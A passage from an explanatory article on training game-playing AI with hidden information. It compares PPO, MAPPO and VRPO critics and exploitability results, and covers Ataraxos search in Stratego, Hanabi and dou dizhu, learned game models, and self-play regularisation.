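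In matching pennies, the critic correctly predicts 0 both before and after the first player chooses heads, so δ₀ = 0. The second player's random choice then makes δ₁ either +1 or −1, so the estimated advantage of heads is +λ or −λ instead of 0.

Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, calculates V as an average of separate predictions Q(s, a) for the moves the current policy might make:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

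The new estimate is

Â = Q(s₀, a₀) − V(s₀) + δ⁺₀ + λδ⁺₁ + λ²δ⁺₂ + …, where δ⁺ₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

The later terms now compare what happened with the value of the move the player actually made. In matching pennies, the critic predicts +1 if the second player chooses heads and −1 if they choose tails. The reward matches the prediction either way, so δ⁺₁ = 0 and the estimated advantage is exactly 0.

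The critic doesn't have to be perfect. If it had learned only +0.8 and −0.8, the estimate at λ = 1 would be +0.2 or −0.2, with a variance of 0.04, compared with 1 for the standard estimate. Fan and Farina prove that at λ = 1 the new estimate gives the correct policy gradient on average, however inaccurate the critic is. They also prove that if the new critic is accurate enough, the new estimate has a smaller average squared error than the standard estimate, even if the standard estimate uses a perfect critic.

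The required accuracy can be high. In matching pennies, the proof requires every predicted value to be within 0.25 of the true value. With λ = 0.95 and 50 moves left in the game, the allowed error is about 1/37 of the typical size of the noise. Only the guarantee requires this accuracy, so a less accurate critic may still help.

Q-boosting itself uses hidden information. On an opponent's turn, the average in V(s) uses the opponent's actual move probabilities, which in a card game depend on the opponent's hand. The training program can compute this average because it has access to that hand.

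### Hidden information or a better estimator?

Fan and Farina use the name variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO) for PPO with Q-boosting. All three of their experiments on settings include the default values, but the results for those values differ slightly, so the table gives their average exploitability across the three experiments.

| Game | Independent PPO | MAPPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
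| Hex | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| Liar's dice | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.094 |

Giving the critic the hidden information changes exploitability by 7% or less. Switching from MAPPO to VRPO, both of which have a full-information critic, reduces it by 19% to 32%. VRPO also trains its critic on games from earlier rounds, but Fan and Farina got comparable results without this. So most of the improvement in these games comes from how the program uses the hidden information.

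Less noise from future moves cannot be the whole explanation, because VRPO still had lower exploitability than MAPPO at λ = 0. At that setting, every later term vanishes from both formulas and the Q terms in the new one cancel, so both estimates equal r₀ + V(s₁) − V(s₀). Exploitability was 0.080 for VRPO against 0.106 for MAPPO in hex, 0.090 against 0.106 in tic-tac-toe, and 0.092 against 0.104 in liar's dice. VRPO's critic may learn better values because it has a value for each move, so the average over moves can be calculated exactly. An ordinary critic has to learn that average from sampled moves.

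A critic that sees only the player's own information could also learn a value for each move and average over the player's own future moves. Fan and Farina do not report a version of VRPO with such a critic, so we can't tell how much of VRPO's gain depends on seeing the hidden information.

In dou dizhu, VRPO beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points per game and DouZero by 0.286, each over 100,000 deals with a standard error of 0.004. It trained for 2.65 billion steps, slightly more than PerfectDou, but overtook PerfectDou after about 40% of PerfectDou's total steps. Its only reward was the final score. A program can therefore surpass PerfectDou without a bonus based on hidden cards, at least if its critic still receives those cards as input.

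Most of this lead again comes from the peasants. Against PerfectDou's landlord, VRPO's peasants scored 0.811 points per game as a team, 0.210 more than the 0.601 scored by PerfectDou's own peasants. When VRPO's landlord replaced PerfectDou's, the score of PerfectDou's peasants fell by only 0.094.

The match does not isolate the effect of Q-boosting, because VRPO differs from PerfectDou in many other ways. VRPO builds a complicated play in several steps with at most 35 options each, so it can learn which kickers to choose. Its network also reads the whole game so far, not just the last fifteen moves. Results for independent PPO or MAPPO in dou dizhu would have shown how much these changes contributed, but Fan and Farina do not report any.

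The researchers trained VRPO, independent PPO and MAPPO in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where a player can bet up to 200 times the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. Over the first 10,000 rounds of training, VRPO's advantage estimates varied significantly less than those of the other two methods. MAPPO's critic also receives both hands, so access to the cards was not enough on its own to produce this reduction. The measure is imperfect because advantages also vary when some moves really are better than others.

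VRPO then played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If the ±19 is one standard error, as in the dou dizhu results, the lead is only 1.7 standard errors, and Fan and Farina do not call it decisive. It is still a good result for a program that does no search during play, since always folding would lose 750 thousandths per hand.

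### Strong Stratego without a full-information critic

Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos programs provide evidence from the opposite direction. The best known plays Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, and each piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it fights.

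One network both chooses moves and predicts the result. Its input includes the player's own pieces, the public history of the game and a rough estimate of each enemy piece's type, based on the assumption that the opponent set up and moved at random. It does not include the true types of the hidden pieces. The network therefore has an own-information critic, and policy training in Stratego did not use PTIE.

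Ataraxos uses the hidden pieces at a later stage. After self-play finished, Sokota and colleagues trained a separate belief network to predict the true types of the opponent's pieces from what the player can see. The program uses this network to search before each move.

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. The program tries each legal move on these boards. The policy then plays the next 39 moves for both sides, giving 1,000 trial games in total.
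3. For each candidate move, the program averages the predicted results at the end of its trial games.
4. It shifts the policy's probabilities towards the moves with better averages and draws its move from the new probabilities.

Both sides in the trial games act only on what they could really see. This avoids the main error of the older bridge programs, whose simulated players could see every card. The final probabilities are

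π_search(a) ∝ [ exp(q(a)) · ρ(a)^0.002 · π(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022)

where q(a) is the average predicted result on a scale from −1 to 1, π is the trained policy and ρ is a simple random policy. If there were two moves to which both π and ρ gave equal probability, an average just 0.02 higher would raise the better move's probability to 71%. The factor involving π keeps the search close to the trained policy. Without it, the program played far worse than with no search at all, which Sokota and colleagues attribute to the search exploiting quirks of its own policy that other opponents don't share.

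In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, and he had been told that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at that year's world championship.

The policy alone scored 2095 Elo and the full search scored 2218, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% for the search against the policy alone. When the search assumed that the opponent had moved at random, instead of using the belief network, it scored 2148. Learning from the true hidden pieces therefore accounts for about 70 of the 123 points gained, although the 95% intervals of the two search results overlap slightly.

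Results in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, show more directly how strong the policy can be without this help. The policy played 50 games without search against each of three players, all two-time Barrage world champions.

| Opponent's world ranking | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 21 | 3 |

The overall record is strong, though the narrow win over the top-ranked player could be luck. The Barrage program also trained with λ = 0, the setting where the own-information critic did so badly in Fan and Farina's games. The critic evidently doesn't always do badly at that setting, perhaps because the Barrage program trained for much longer. Sokota and colleagues do not report a Stratego program with a full-information critic, so such a critic might have produced an even stronger policy or reached the same strength sooner.

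### Hanabi and dou dizhu

Sokota and colleagues used the same general design for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. One network again produces both the policy and the value prediction, which indicates that the critic also received only the player's own view. The table shows how much the program gained when every player used search with a belief network.

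| Players | Score without search | Score with search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

With search, the program set a new record for every number of players. These results don't separate the belief network's contribution from that of search itself, but the search needs some way to generate the cards a player can't see.

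The dou dizhu program beat PerfectDou by 0.199 points per game (standard error 0.015) and DouZero by 0.350 (0.016). Sokota and colleagues do not state what information its critic received, but its policy is probably the one from VRPO, which had a full-information critic. The policy's scores without search are identical to VRPO's, including those for each role. Most of the training settings also match, and Fan and Farina worked on both papers.

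If so, this program uses hidden cards twice, first in the critic and then in the belief network. Search raised the lead over PerfectDou from 0.152 to 0.199. Against the policy without search, it gained 0.120 points for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, each with a standard error of nearly 0.04. These results barely support Sokota and colleagues' claim that search helped the peasants in particular.

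### When the program must learn the rules too

All of these programs train on a simulator that already has the correct rules. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) instead study programs that learn their own model of the game and practise inside it, which is useful when real games are slow or expensive. They argue that such a model has to receive both players' observations and moves during training, because otherwise it cannot separate the rules from the opponent's habits.

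They demonstrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round with paper counts double. A model that received both moves learned the payoffs perfectly. When the model received only one player's moves, its error grew during training and ended up above that of an untrained model. As the opponent's policy changed, the same move led to different results, and nothing in the model's input explained the difference.

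This is a stronger case for training on hidden information than any of the critic experiments, but it concerns a different problem. A critic given only a player's own information is supposed to average over what the opponent might do, whereas a model of the rules should stay correct when the opponent changes.

### Does self-play reach an equilibrium?

Self-play tends to cycle rather than settle at the equilibrium developers hope for. This happens in matching pennies even with perfect values and no noise.

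Let x be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds 1/2, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player wants to match, so its update moves x in the direction of y. The second player wants to mismatch, so its update moves y away from x. One round of updates with step size s gives

x_new = x + s·y and y_new = y − s·x

The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + s² each round. With s = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds, and the two policies spiral outwards until they reach the limits of 0 and 1.

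Regularisation adds a pull towards random play. If it removes a fraction k of each player's deviation per round, the factor becomes (1 − k)² + s². With s = 0.1 and k = 0.01, the distance now halves about every 140 rounds. To prevent the outward spiral, k must be above about 0.005 when s = 0.1, but only above about 0.00125 when s = 0.05. Smaller updates therefore allow weaker regularisation, and Ataraxos reduces both together as training proceeds.

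A perfect critic gives the same update on average whether it sees the hidden information or only the player's own. In both cases, the policies therefore spiral outwards without regularisation and inwards with enough of it. Less noise in the updates makes the policies follow either spiral more closely. Fan and Farina's experiments are consistent with this. The table shows exploitability averaged over their three games for different starting weights on regularisation.

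| Regularisation weight | Independent PPO | MAPPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.296 |
| 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.114 |

With too little regularisation, the ranking reverses, and VRPO is by far the most exploitable. Its policies may have adapted to each other's latest changes more efficiently because there was less noise. The table also shows that VRPO's lead is smaller when each method uses its own best regularisation weight. In liar's dice, VRPO's best result in this experiment is 0.099 and independent PPO's is 0.102, a difference well within the noise.

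Rudolph and colleagues also found that regularisation matters a great deal. Their policy-gradient methods did best on average when the weight on randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas common software libraries use 0.01 or less. They suggest that these low weights may be why earlier researchers thought PPO worked poorly in these games.

There are proofs that regularised self-play converges for two players with opposed rewards. Fan and Farina cite a result that a regularised policy-gradient method gets within any chosen distance of an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the number of positions. That number is enormous in large card games, so the result gives little assurance in practice.

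The type of regularisation also affects which policy training produces. A constant pull towards random play leaves the policy slightly too random in most games. Holeček and Lisý note that magnetic mirror descent, a relative of PPO with a fixed pull of this kind, is guaranteed to reach only a near-equilibrium. Regularised Nash dynamics instead pulls the policy towards a recent version of itself and periodically updates that version, which in theory leads to an exact equilibrium. The proofs assume exact calculations, which neural networks trained on sampled games only approximate.

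These guarantees do not cover dou dizhu, because it has three players and the two peasants cannot share their hands. Even an equilibrium might be poor, because each peasant could be playing as well as possible given how the other plays, while both would do better if they changed together. Exploitability, as Fan and Farina define it for several players, would not reveal this, because it covers only changes by one player at a time.

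Match results can't settle the question either. In its dou dizhu matches, VRPO always played its most likely move, which works against a fixed opponent but could make it predictable to one that adapts. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý trained new opponents specifically to beat each finished policy. The best of these gained a total of 0.168 points over the two seats against one of their programs and 0.356 against the same algorithm trained without a learned model, though the two programs were about equally strong in direct matches.

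The same test could be run on PerfectDou by training new opponents against versions with and without a full-information critic. This would show whether seeing the hidden cards during training makes the policy harder to exploit or mainly better at beating DouZero.
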